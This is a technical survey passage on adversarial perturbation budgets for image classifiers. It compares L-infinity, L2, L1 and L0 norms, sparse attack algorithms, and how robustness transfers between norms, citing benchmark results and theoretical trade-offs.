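If each coordinate changes by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the average squared change is ε²/3. The squares add up to about dε²/3 over d coordinates, so the Euclidean length of the change is typically about ε√(d/3). For a square colour image, √(d/3) is the width in pixels, so the length is about 1.00 for a 32-pixel-wide image at ε = 8/255 and 3.5 for a 224-pixel-wide image at ε = 4/255.

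An experiment with random noise gives this rule some support. Siedel and colleagues chose noise ranges by hand for nine values of p, so that each range would harm an ordinary classifier by a similar amount. For CIFAR images, the upper limits were 0.15 for L-infinity and 5 for L2, a ratio of 33, close to the 32 the rule predicts. For Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, the upper limits were 0.3 and 20, a ratio of 67, compared with a predicted 64. The lower limits fit less well, with a ratio of 50 for both datasets.

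However, a classifier's robustness to random noise is a poor predictor of its robustness to attacks. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the random noise a linear classifier can withstand is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d.

**Equal gain.** To first order, an L-infinity attacker raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ and an L2 attacker with radius r raises it by r‖g‖₂. The gains are equal when

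r = ε‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ = ε√PR1

where PR1 is the participation ratio of the gradient. This radius therefore depends on the network and the image. It ranges from barely more than ε, when one gradient entry dominates, to the corner displacement, when all entries have the same size. For a Gaussian gradient PR1 is about 2d/π, which gives 1.39 for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 for ImageNet.

Real gradients are less even. PR1 was 35% to 40% of d on the ImageNet networks that Cheng and colleagues measured, so the equal-gain radius at 4/255 would be about 3.6 to 3.8. At the benchmark radius of 3.0, an L2 attacker has the larger first-order gain only if PR1 is below 24% of d. On CIFAR-10, where the benchmark radius is 0.5, the L2 attacker has the larger gain only if PR1 is below 254, or 8% of d. By this standard, the L2 benchmark is milder than the L-infinity benchmark on both datasets for most gradients, and more so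 on CIFAR-10.

Equal gain is the most useful of these definitions for comparing attackers, because it is based on what they can do to the model. But it is only a first-order estimate, and researchers can instead match budgets by the measured success of attacks.

### Distance to a flat boundary

The same factor, √PR1, relates the L2 and L-infinity distances from an image to a flat decision boundary. If w is the vector perpendicular to the boundary, the L2 distance divided by the L-infinity distance is ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂, which lies between 1 and √d.

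In a toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues, the L2 distance reaches the upper end of its range. Images in one class contain a vertical line and those in the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels and ignoring the lines. Changing every pixel by a brings an image to the boundary, so the L-infinity distance is a and the L2 distance is a√d. With a = 0.01 and 28 by 28 pixels, the distances are 0.01 and 0.28.

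For a boundary in a random direction, the ratio is almost constant. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, needed this result for a practical reason. They estimate the size of a network's decision boundary by sampling points and checking how many lie close to it. The theory behind the method uses Euclidean distance, but FGSM, which measures L-infinity distance, is faster. Their theorem says that for a random hyperplane in n dimensions, the expected ratio of the L2 distance to the L-infinity distance is

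√(n/π) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n + 1)/2)

which tends to √(2/π), or 0.798, as n grows. They also prove that the variance is at most (π − 2)/n, so the ratio hardly varies between hyperplanes in high dimension.

The ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance cannot be 0.798 if each distance is measured in its own norm. A perturbation's L2 size is never smaller than its L-infinity size, so the L2 distance to a boundary is at least the L-infinity distance, and the ratio is at least 1. The discrepancy arises because the proof in the appendix in effect measures the L-infinity displacement by its Euclidean length. It sets the L-infinity distance to 1 and represents it by the vector (1, …, 1)/√n, whose Euclidean length is 1 but whose L-infinity size is 1/√n.

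Multiplying by √n corrects the units. The expected ratio is then about √(2n/π), or 44 for CIFAR-10, and the scaled variance bound gives a standard deviation of at most 1.07. The uncorrected value, 0.798, is the cosine of the angle between a random direction and its sign vector, the same limit that Anderson and Berg found.

The error barely affects the method, which only requires the two distances to be proportional. They are proportional for a fixed n, whichever constant is right. The error would matter when comparing boundary sizes between datasets with different numbers of coordinates, or when using 0.798 to convert one budget into another. On CIFAR-10, that conversion would turn 8/255 into an L2 radius of 0.025 instead of 1.39.

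Burfitt and colleagues apply the theorem to trained networks because, they argue, decision boundaries near the data are flat in almost all directions. A flat boundary gives a ratio of √PR1, but its direction need not be random. If the cosine were 0.6, as for the ImageNet networks above, the ratio in 3,072 dimensions would be 33, rather than the 44 expected for a random direction.

### A volume rule that counts pixels

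In their work on provable defences, Wong and colleagues chose L2 budgets so that the L2 ball would have about the same volume as the L-infinity ball. They used the conversion r = ε√(d/π), which they describe as an overestimate "within a constant factor". The resulting radius is about 17% larger than the exact one, a factor of roughly √(e/2). For MNIST with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.58 instead of 1.36.

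A constant factor in the radius changes the volume by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. On MNIST, the chosen ball has about 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the cube, although its radius is off by only 17%, a modest error for a rule of thumb.

Their CIFAR-10 figure has a larger problem. They give an L2 radius of 36/255 for a budget of 2/255, but with d = 3,072 the rule gives 2/255 × √(3,072/π), or about 62/255. The published number fits d = 1,024, since 2/255 × √(1,024/π) is about 36/255. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, but the attacker can change three colour values in each, so d should be 3,072. MNIST images are grey, with one value per pixel, so the problem does not arise there.

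For an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 54/255. Wong and colleagues used an L2 budget of 36/255, which is a third smaller, even though the rule was meant to overestimate the equal-volume radius. Their proofs remain valid for 36/255, but their L2 and L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 do not compare budgets of equal volume, because the L2 task is easier than it would be at 54/255.

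### How far attacks actually move

Corner displacement is a maximum, and many attacks stop well short of it. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured the lengths of attacks on ImageNet networks with an L-infinity budget of 16 levels. They report the root-mean-square change per coordinate, which is the Euclidean length divided by √d and can be at most 16. For 224 by 224 images on the 0 to 1 scale, it corresponds to these lengths:

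| Attack | Root-mean-square change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 levels | about 11 |
| PGD with momentum | about 12 levels | about 18 |
| FGSM | close to 16 levels | close to 24 |

PGD moved images less far than uniform random noise would under the same budget, with a root-mean-square change of 7 levels compared with 9.2 for the noise. The 7-level change also limits how many coordinates can have reached the edge of the budget. If a share s of them changed by the full 16 levels, the root-mean-square change would be at least 16√s, so s was at most 19%.

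How far an attack moves an image within the budget matters for transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of updating the image, using four source networks and nine targets, and stopped each attack at the same loss on the source. The attacks that moved images further in Euclidean distance generally transferred better. Adding a loss term that rewarded distance improved transfer in every case, which is better evidence that distance helps than the correlation alone. When they ran every attack to a root-mean-square change of 15 levels, almost all transferred about equally well. This is not very surprising, because the maximum change was 16 levels, so nearly every coordinate was close to the limit and the attacks could differ in little except the signs of their changes.

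*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found the same pattern in a large study of transfer to real computer-vision systems. The correlation between a perturbation's L2 length and the misclassification rate exceeded 0.8, and increasing the L2 length while holding the L-infinity size at 0.1 could improve transfer. Some of the apparent progress in transfer attacks under L-infinity budgets may therefore come from perturbations with greater L2 length within the same budget. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both norms so that readers can tell whether an attack improved because its perturbations had a better direction or because they were longer.

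Olivier and Raj (2023) describe PGD differently. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, they estimate how common successful perturbations are around an image, and for L-infinity they count only the corners of the cube because, they say, strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. If that means the largest change reaches ε, it is compatible with the measurements above, because only one coordinate has to change that much. But it doesn't put the perturbation at a corner, where every coordinate changes by ε.

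The two papers also define the attack differently. Olivier and Raj take sign steps, which move every coordinate by the same amount each time. The update Chen and colleagues write down adds the gradient itself, which barely moves the many coordinates where the gradient is small. They also stop the attack once the loss reaches a set value. Both choices would shorten the perturbation. A PGD attack that takes sign steps and runs for longer could end much nearer a corner, so the figure of 7 levels applies only to this version of PGD.

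## What changes when the budget is set in L2, L1 or L0 instead?

An L-infinity attack changes nearly every coordinate by a small amount. An L2 attack puts most of its change where the gradient is large, while L1 and L0 attacks change a few coordinates a lot and leave the rest unchanged. Good perturbations are easiest to find under L-infinity and L2 and harder to find under L1, and under L0 the attacker has to search over combinations of coordinates.

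### What the perturbations resemble

Sensor noise is the usual comparison for an L2 budget. If a camera adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each of d coordinates, the total error almost always has a Euclidean length close to σ√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, a standard deviation of 2.3 levels gives a length of about 0.5, the usual L2 budget. The largest of the 3,072 errors is typically eight or nine levels, close to the usual L-infinity budget of eight. The two budgets therefore allow roughly the same amount of random noise but differ mainly in what a deliberate attacker can do.

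The comparison with noise fails because noise isn't chosen to change the score, so its effects on a linear score mostly cancel, as they do with random signs. Real camera noise also grows with brightness, whereas an L2 budget treats dark and bright coordinates alike.

L1 and L0 perturbations look more like dead sensor pixels, specks of dust or transmission errors. But a dead pixel's location is random and stays the same in every image, while an attacker picks new pixels for each one. A sticker on a road sign is also a poor match for an L0 budget. On a 224 by 224 image, a 32 by 32 pixel sticker covers 1,024 pixels, ten times the largest budget in recent ImageNet tests of sparse attacks. A budget that large would also let the attacker scatter changes across the whole image, while a sticker covers only one patch.

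### Bringing a perturbation back within the budget

After each gradient step, a projected attack has to move to the nearest perturbation within the budget. Suppose a step has produced the perturbation (0.4, 0.3, 0.05), and the budget is 0.25, or one coordinate for L0. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the four projections are:

| Norm | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | clip each coordinate at 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.05) |
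| L2 | multiply every coordinate by 0.50 | (0.20, 0.15, 0.025) |
| L1 | reduce each coordinate by 0.225, stopping at zero | (0.175, 0.075, 0) |
| L0 | keep the largest coordinate and set the rest to zero | (0.4, 0, 0) |

The L-infinity projection clips the large changes so that they are equal in size, while the L2 projection rescales all the changes in proportion. The L1 projection removes the small changes and shrinks the large ones. The L0 projection leaves the largest change as it was.

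### How the pixel range reshapes the L1 budget

The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no coordinate can change by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least 12 coordinates to use the full budget. The corners of the L1 ball, where all the change is in one coordinate, lie far outside the set of valid images. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) analyzed how this affects the attack.

If pixel values were unbounded, the best linear step would put the whole L1 budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient. Because they are bounded, the attacker moves that coordinate to the end of its range, then does the same for the coordinate with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out. If the budget is 1.2 and the top three coordinates can move by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the step changes them by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. In an image with uniformly random pixel values, a coordinate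 can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of ε is enough to change slightly more than 2ε coordinates, or about 25 of the 3,072 for ε = 12.

An attack with 100 steps makes slow progress if it changes only 25 coordinates at a time. Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, starts by moving a fifth of all coordinates, about 614, by equal amounts. At regular intervals it resets that number to two thirds of the coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far. By the end, each step changes roughly 2ε coordinates on average. The stronger version also starts with a budget of 3ε, then uses 2ε, and keeps to the real budget only for the last 40% of its steps.

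Earlier L1 attacks also projected incorrectly. They moved to the nearest point of the diamond and then clipped to the pixel range, which can leave much of the budget unused. For example, with two coordinates at 0.9 and 0.5, a budget of 0.4 and a proposed change of (0.5, 0.3), projecting onto the diamond alone gives (0.3, 0.1). The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses half the budget. The correct projection is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it. Finding this projection takes time proportional to d log d, the same as for the diamond alone.

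These corrections lowered published estimates of robustness. Croce and Hein ran 100-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that Rice and colleagues had trained against L2 perturbations. At an L1 budget of 12, its accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE, an earlier L1 form of PGD, and 27.1% under l1-APGD. Another network's accuracy was 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under l1-APGD.

The success of L1 adversarial training also depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Earlier teams found that adversarial training with L1 steps failed, and one of their models had less than 8% robust accuracy at this budget. When Croce and Hein trained on l1-APGD examples instead, the network reached 60.3% under their L1 version of AutoAttack. They suspect that the older attack changed almost the same number of coordinates every time, so the network learned to resist only those perturbations, but they have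 no final explanation.

### Finding the pixels to change under L0

There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker must also choose their new colours. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest L0 perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The gradient of the number of changed coordinates is zero wherever it exists, so it can't guide the search.

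The L0 projection is simple but works poorly in an ordinary gradient attack. Suppose the budget is one coordinate and the current perturbation is (0.4, 0). If the next step adds 0.1 to the second coordinate, the projection sets it back to zero. Repeating the step ten times gives the same result, even if changing the second coordinate would have worked better. Under L1 the attack could shift the change gradually from one coordinate to the other, but under L0 the intermediate points exceed the budget. *SegPAR* (2026) describes PGD₀, an L0 version of PGD, as prone to local optima for this reason.

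The first approach, Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), was greedy. As Carlini and Wagner summarise it, JSMA uses gradients to estimate how changing a pair of coordinates would affect each class. It considers only pairs that raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the others, and picks the pair with the largest product of these two effects. It repeats this until the classification changes or it reaches a limit. The attack could not run on ImageNet because an Inception v3 input has 268,203 coordinates, so each step would have to examine about 2³⁶ pairs.

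*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses an evolutionary search that needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for a pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, compares each new candidate with the one it would replace, and keeps the better of the two.

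Changing one pixel fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original test images and 63.5% to 72.9% of the images in Kaggle's version of the test set. Some of the Kaggle images had already been blurred, rotated or given random bad pixels, which may have made them easier to attack, but Su and colleagues also used a more restricted attack on the original images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later used the same search settings but counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. It describes this as a change in definition, so the earlier rates may include images that the network already got wrong.

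An attacker who changes only one pixel hardly needs a sophisticated search. If each of the pixel's three colour channels is set to 0 or 255, there are eight possible colours and 1,024 positions, so the attacker could try all 8,192 combinations in less time than the full evolutionary search takes. This could miss the best colour, which might be an intermediate one. With three pixels, there are about 90 billion combinations.

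**A smooth count.** σ-zero replaces the L0 count with a sum that has a useful gradient:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimises the classification loss plus this sum divided by d. The smooth count alone leaves tiny changes in every coordinate, so after each step the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the network misclassifies the image and falls otherwise.

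Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on networks trained to resist other kinds of perturbation. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, it had to change a median of 11 coordinates, compared with 24 for the best earlier fast attack. An older, slower attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies had to change 16.

Other attacks fix the number of pixels and search for the best set. Sparse-PGD uses gradients to adjust a map of pixel locations and a separate set of pixel values. Sparse-RS swaps randomly chosen pixels in and out, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two ideas in an attack called GRS, which uses the gradient to propose swaps and the true loss to decide whether to keep them.

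The paper first measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of an L0 attacker's changes. Such an attacker can turn a nearly black pixel white, a change so large that the gradient at the starting value may no longer apply. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel to the perturbation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. The gradient's signs were more useful. Setting each colour channel of an added pixel to the extreme suggested by its sign gave the best of the eight extreme colours 26% to 36% of the time on those CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance.

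Checking the true loss before accepting a swap matters most where the gradient is a poor guide to how the loss will change. When GRS accepted every proposed swap, as Sparse-PGD does, accuracy under attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. The full version of GRS reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 6.0% by changing five pixels and to 0.1% by changing ten. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 to 3.3% by changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image.

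No single attack is best in every norm. Scionis and colleagues built a mix of attacks for each norm by adding whichever attack improved the result most per query. At the smallest query limit, σ-zero received 80% of the L0 queries, and variants of APGD received most of the L1 and L-infinity queries. Under L2, three attacks each received at least a quarter of the queries.

Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their L0 mix, which can make a defence look too strong. Their L0 ranking places sTRADES, a CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks, first. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured that network at 85.8% accuracy under σ-zero with 20 changed pixels, but at 58.0% under GRS. Some of its lead may therefore come from misleading gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not give a faithful result for defences that obscure the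 gradient.

### Counting coordinates or pixels

L0 results also depend on whether the budget counts coordinates, as in σ-zero, or pixels, as in GRS. A budget of 24 coordinates can affect from 8 to 24 pixels, so a median of 11 under σ-zero is not directly comparable with a budget of 11 pixels.

The choice of whether to count coordinates, pixels or groups affects which perturbation an attack finds, as well as how its size is measured. An attack that minimises changed coordinates may scatter them over many pixels, which is wasteful if the budget counts pixels, because changing a second or third colour in the same pixel doesn't raise the count. Carlini and Wagner consider it unrealistic to let an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers separate versions of one attack for coordinates, pixels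 and larger groups. Counting groups is better suited to modelling a sticker, because many neighbouring pixels can change and still count as one group.

### One framework for three norms

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared L0, L2 and L-infinity using the same basic attack on the same networks. They minimised

size of δ + c × f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the target class is from having the highest score, and becomes zero once it does. A small c keeps the perturbation small but may not change the answer, so they searched for the smallest value that worked.

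Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a term that is low when the input is misclassified. Gradient descent can minimise this sum directly for L2, but it works poorly for L-infinity because the size term penalises only the largest change. If two changes are nearly equal, reducing one lets the other grow, and the attack can alternate between them without improving. For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

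Their L0 attack first runs the L2 attack on the whole image. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes to the result and permanently restores the least useful one to its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. The procedure can't remove any more pixels from the final set, but a different set might be smaller.

The table gives the mean size of the perturbations that made undefended networks assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class.

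| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 pixels | 13 pixels | 410 pixels |
| L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 (41 levels) | 0.013 (3.3 levels) | 0.006 (1.5 levels) |

The ImageNet attack changed an average of 410 pixels, far more than the others, but that is under 0.5% of a 299 by 299 image, compared with 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for MNIST. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, so a random target may be very unlike the original. When any wrong class counted as success, the mean fell to 48 pixels.

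### Matching budgets by their effect

These results give a rough way to convert between norms. To achieve the same task against the CIFAR-10 network, an attack typically has to change 13 pixels, move the image a Euclidean distance of 0.33, or change every coordinate by up to 3.3/255. The L2 figure is about 25 times the L-infinity figure, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 budget of about 0.8. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is therefore milder than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as the first-order comparison also suggested.

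The exchange rate depends on the network. It is 11 for the MNIST network and about 160 for the ImageNet one, and training either network to resist perturbations in one of the norms would change it. The rate also depends on how good the attacks are. JSMA changed an average of at least 58 coordinates on CIFAR-10, so a rate based on JSMA would have made L0 budgets look much less dangerous than they are.

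Duhme and colleagues matched budgets this way to compare the shapes of perturbations, setting each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of normal. They used nine network architectures and four datasets, and varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05.

Values of p between 1 and 2 give a gradual transition between L1 and L2. Suppose one gradient entry is half as large as another. If we ignore the pixel range, the best linear step changes the coordinate with the smaller entry half as much as the other under p = 2, a quarter as much under p = 1.5 and a tenth as much under p = 1.3. This ratio approaches zero as p approaches 1.

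Duhme and colleagues looked for perturbations that were both sparse and smooth. They measured sparsity by how unequal the changes are, so thousands of tiny changes matter less than they would in an L0 count. One of their two sparsity measures uses the ratio of the perturbation's L1 norm to its L2 norm, which is the square root of its participation ratio. They measured smoothness by how much the perturbation changed when they blurred it, filtered out its fine detail or predicted each pixel from its neighbours. They then rescaled all five scores to run from 0 to 1 and chose the value of p that gave the highest minimum score.

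The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, they varied more and were usually between 1.4 and 1.5. Adversarial training made the results less consistent. For one transformer, the average best value rose from 1.3 to 1.7.

The smoothness result needs some caution because the formulas measure the absolute size of the difference between a perturbation and its blurred version. Doubling a perturbation doubles this difference without changing the perturbation's shape. When budgets are matched by success, attacks near p = 2 probably need the least Euclidean length, so they may score as smoother partly because their perturbations are shorter. Scaling a perturbation doesn't change the two sparsity measures, so they don't have this problem.

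The attack algorithm also affected the results. The team used l1-APGD at p = 1 and AFW, which works only for p above 1, at higher values. They included p = 1.01 to check whether AFW would give nearly the same perturbations as l1-APGD. The scores jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01, even though the two norms are almost identical. Measured by the number of nonzero pixels, l1-APGD produced less sparse perturbations than AFW on most networks. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the L0 counts and the rest of the discussion support the version given here.) This difference may partly explain the surprising finding that sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1.

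Attacks near p = 1 also had to change almost the whole image to fool adversarially trained networks. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works especially well against sparse attacks. Their matching rule contributes to this effect, since a more robust network gets a larger ε, and a larger L1 budget has to spread over more pixels once the first ones reach the end of their range. They did not test L-infinity or any other p above 2, so their preference for p between 1.3 and 1.5 is only relative to L1 and L2.

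## Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

Robustness carries over between some norms but not others. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations is usually fairly robust to L2 attacks at the standard budget, but L1 attacks at their standard budget make it misclassify most images. Training against several norms at once removes much of this weakness, but the network is then somewhat less robust in each norm than one trained for that norm alone.

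Geometry alone guarantees little robustness in another norm, because the guarantee covers only the largest ball of that norm that fits inside the original one. On CIFAR-10, robustness at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an L2 budget of 0.031, and robustness at an L2 budget of 0.5 guarantees it only up to an L-infinity budget of 2.3/255. The gap between the guaranteed budget and the usual one is widest between L-infinity and L1, since 8/255 guarantees an L1 budget of only 0.031 and the usual L1 budget of 12 is nearly 400 times as large.

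### Networks trained on a single norm

Trained networks do better than these guarantees, and how much better depends on the pair of norms. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained the same small architecture, a PreAct ResNet-18, separately for each norm. The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of test images the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

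| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

Under L2 attack, the network trained on L-infinity is only 9 points behind the one trained on L2, and the network trained on L1 is only 4 points behind. Little robustness carries over between L-infinity and L1 in either direction. Croce and Hein find this reasonable because L-infinity and L1 perturbations look so different, with L2 as an intermediate case.

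Larger and newer networks follow the same pattern. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks. One, from Stutz and colleagues, scored zero in every norm. Its method relies on rejecting suspicious inputs and, according to Croce and Hein, is not robust without that option. The other 11 have an average accuracy of 60.7% under L-infinity, 65.6% under L2 and 10.2% under L1. The L2 figure is the highest partly because the L2 budget of 0.5 is mild. The loss is smaller in *Auto-ART* (2026), where ten RobustBench models drop 23.5 points on average when scored on their worst norm instead of L-infinity, compared with about 50 points for these 11.

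On ImageNet, where the L2 budget of 3.0 is more demanding, five of the ten L-infinity networks in the same study keep 20% to 34% accuracy under L2 and 35% to 41% under L1. The other five keep less than 9% under either norm.

Architecture may explain part of the difference. At an L2 budget of 2, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 16% and 18% for two ResNet-50s trained on L-infinity, but 40% and 45% for two vision transformers. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast under L1 on CIFAR-10. Their L-infinity-trained transformer, ViT-B, reached 32.6%, while a wide residual network trained the same way reached 8.0%. Under L-infinity, however, the transformer was weaker, at 31.0% against 44.1% for the residual network.

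An L-infinity-trained network has been trained only on small changes to each coordinate, so an L1 attacker should do best by making large ones. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests this by capping how far an L1 attack may move any one coordinate and looking for the smallest cap that preserves 95% of the attack's effect. Against an L1-trained network, a cap of 32 levels was enough. Against L-infinity-trained transformers, no cap tried preserved 95% of l1-APGD's effect on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But the older SLIDE attack kept 95% of its effect against the same kind of transformer with caps of 64 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, so the result depends partly on the attack.

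### A problem in which the trade-off must exist

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple classification problem no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise
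- d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α

Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 3, so η is 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sum of all 10,000 has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

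An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1, but would need a budget of 300 to reduce the sum of the weak features from 300 to zero.

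Attacked inputs from opposite classes can follow the same distribution. When the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of an input from class +1, the input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. When the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input from class −1, the result also has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. A classifier cannot tell these two kinds of input apart, so if it answers +1 on a share q of them, it is right on a share q of the first kind and 1 − q of the second. The same holds with the classes swapped.

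The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%. With the numbers above, the strong feature alone gives 95% under the L-infinity attack and 5% under the L1 attack, while the weak sum gives 0.13% and 99.87%. An attacker who adapts to the classifier does at least as much damage, so average accuracy over the two norms is at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves.

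The result depends on the budgets. If the L1 budget were 0.9 instead of 2, an attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier using only that feature would keep its 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorem shows how a conflict between norms can arise, but experiments are needed to find out whether images contain one.

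The proof extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual. Making the weak features look like the other class takes an L2 perturbation of size 2α (6 in the example), however many features there are, while flipping the strong feature takes one of size 2. Neither kind of feature becomes overwhelmingly safer as d grows, which fits with L2 being the intermediate case.

### The cost on real images

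On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. They attacked each training image in both norms. The MAX method trains on whichever adversarial example has the higher loss, while AVG trains on both.

| Trained on | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| AVG | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
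| MAX | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one network matched both specialists and failed on the same images in each norm, it would reach 66.2% under both attacks. MAX falls 5 points short. Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had enough capacity to fit it. The shortfall appears on new images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they fail to find features that are robust to both attacks.

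The result was worse on MNIST, usually the easier dataset. With budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, the three specialists reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% in their own norms. By the same reasoning, a single network could have reached 71.8% under all three, but AVG reached 49.9% and MAX 52.4%.

Gradient masking accounts for part of this shortfall. The L-infinity network learns first-layer filters that output 0 for any pixel value below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot activate these filters. An L2 or L1 attacker can activate them by raising a few pixels well above 0.3, but the gradient through a filter is 0 where the pixel is 0, so PGD cannot use it to find these changes. PGD therefore finds few L2 perturbations that fool the network, which still classifies 78.1% of images correctly. The Boundary Attack, which uses only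 the network's predictions, reduces accuracy to 14.0%.

Joint training with gradient attacks can have the same problem. The AVG and MAX networks also learned these thresholds, which weakened their L1 and L2 training attacks, so the training loss fell without a matching gain in robustness. The L-infinity network even has a lower training loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, although the robustness of the L1 and L2 networks was genuine.

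### Attacks that mix norms

An attacker can combine two norms on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that use a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing has no advantage over the stronger of the two attacks alone. If the full L-infinity budget lowers the correct class's score by 0.4 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 0.6, half of each lowers it by 0.5, which is less than L1 alone.

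On the CIFAR-10 network trained with MAX, mixing L-infinity and L1 reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh consider this consistent with the linear prediction, although the prediction was no drop. Mixing L-infinity with small rotations and shifts reduced accuracy more. In networks trained on both types of perturbation, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Their theory also predicts this, because a rotation moves features instead of adding to them.

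### Training for several norms at once

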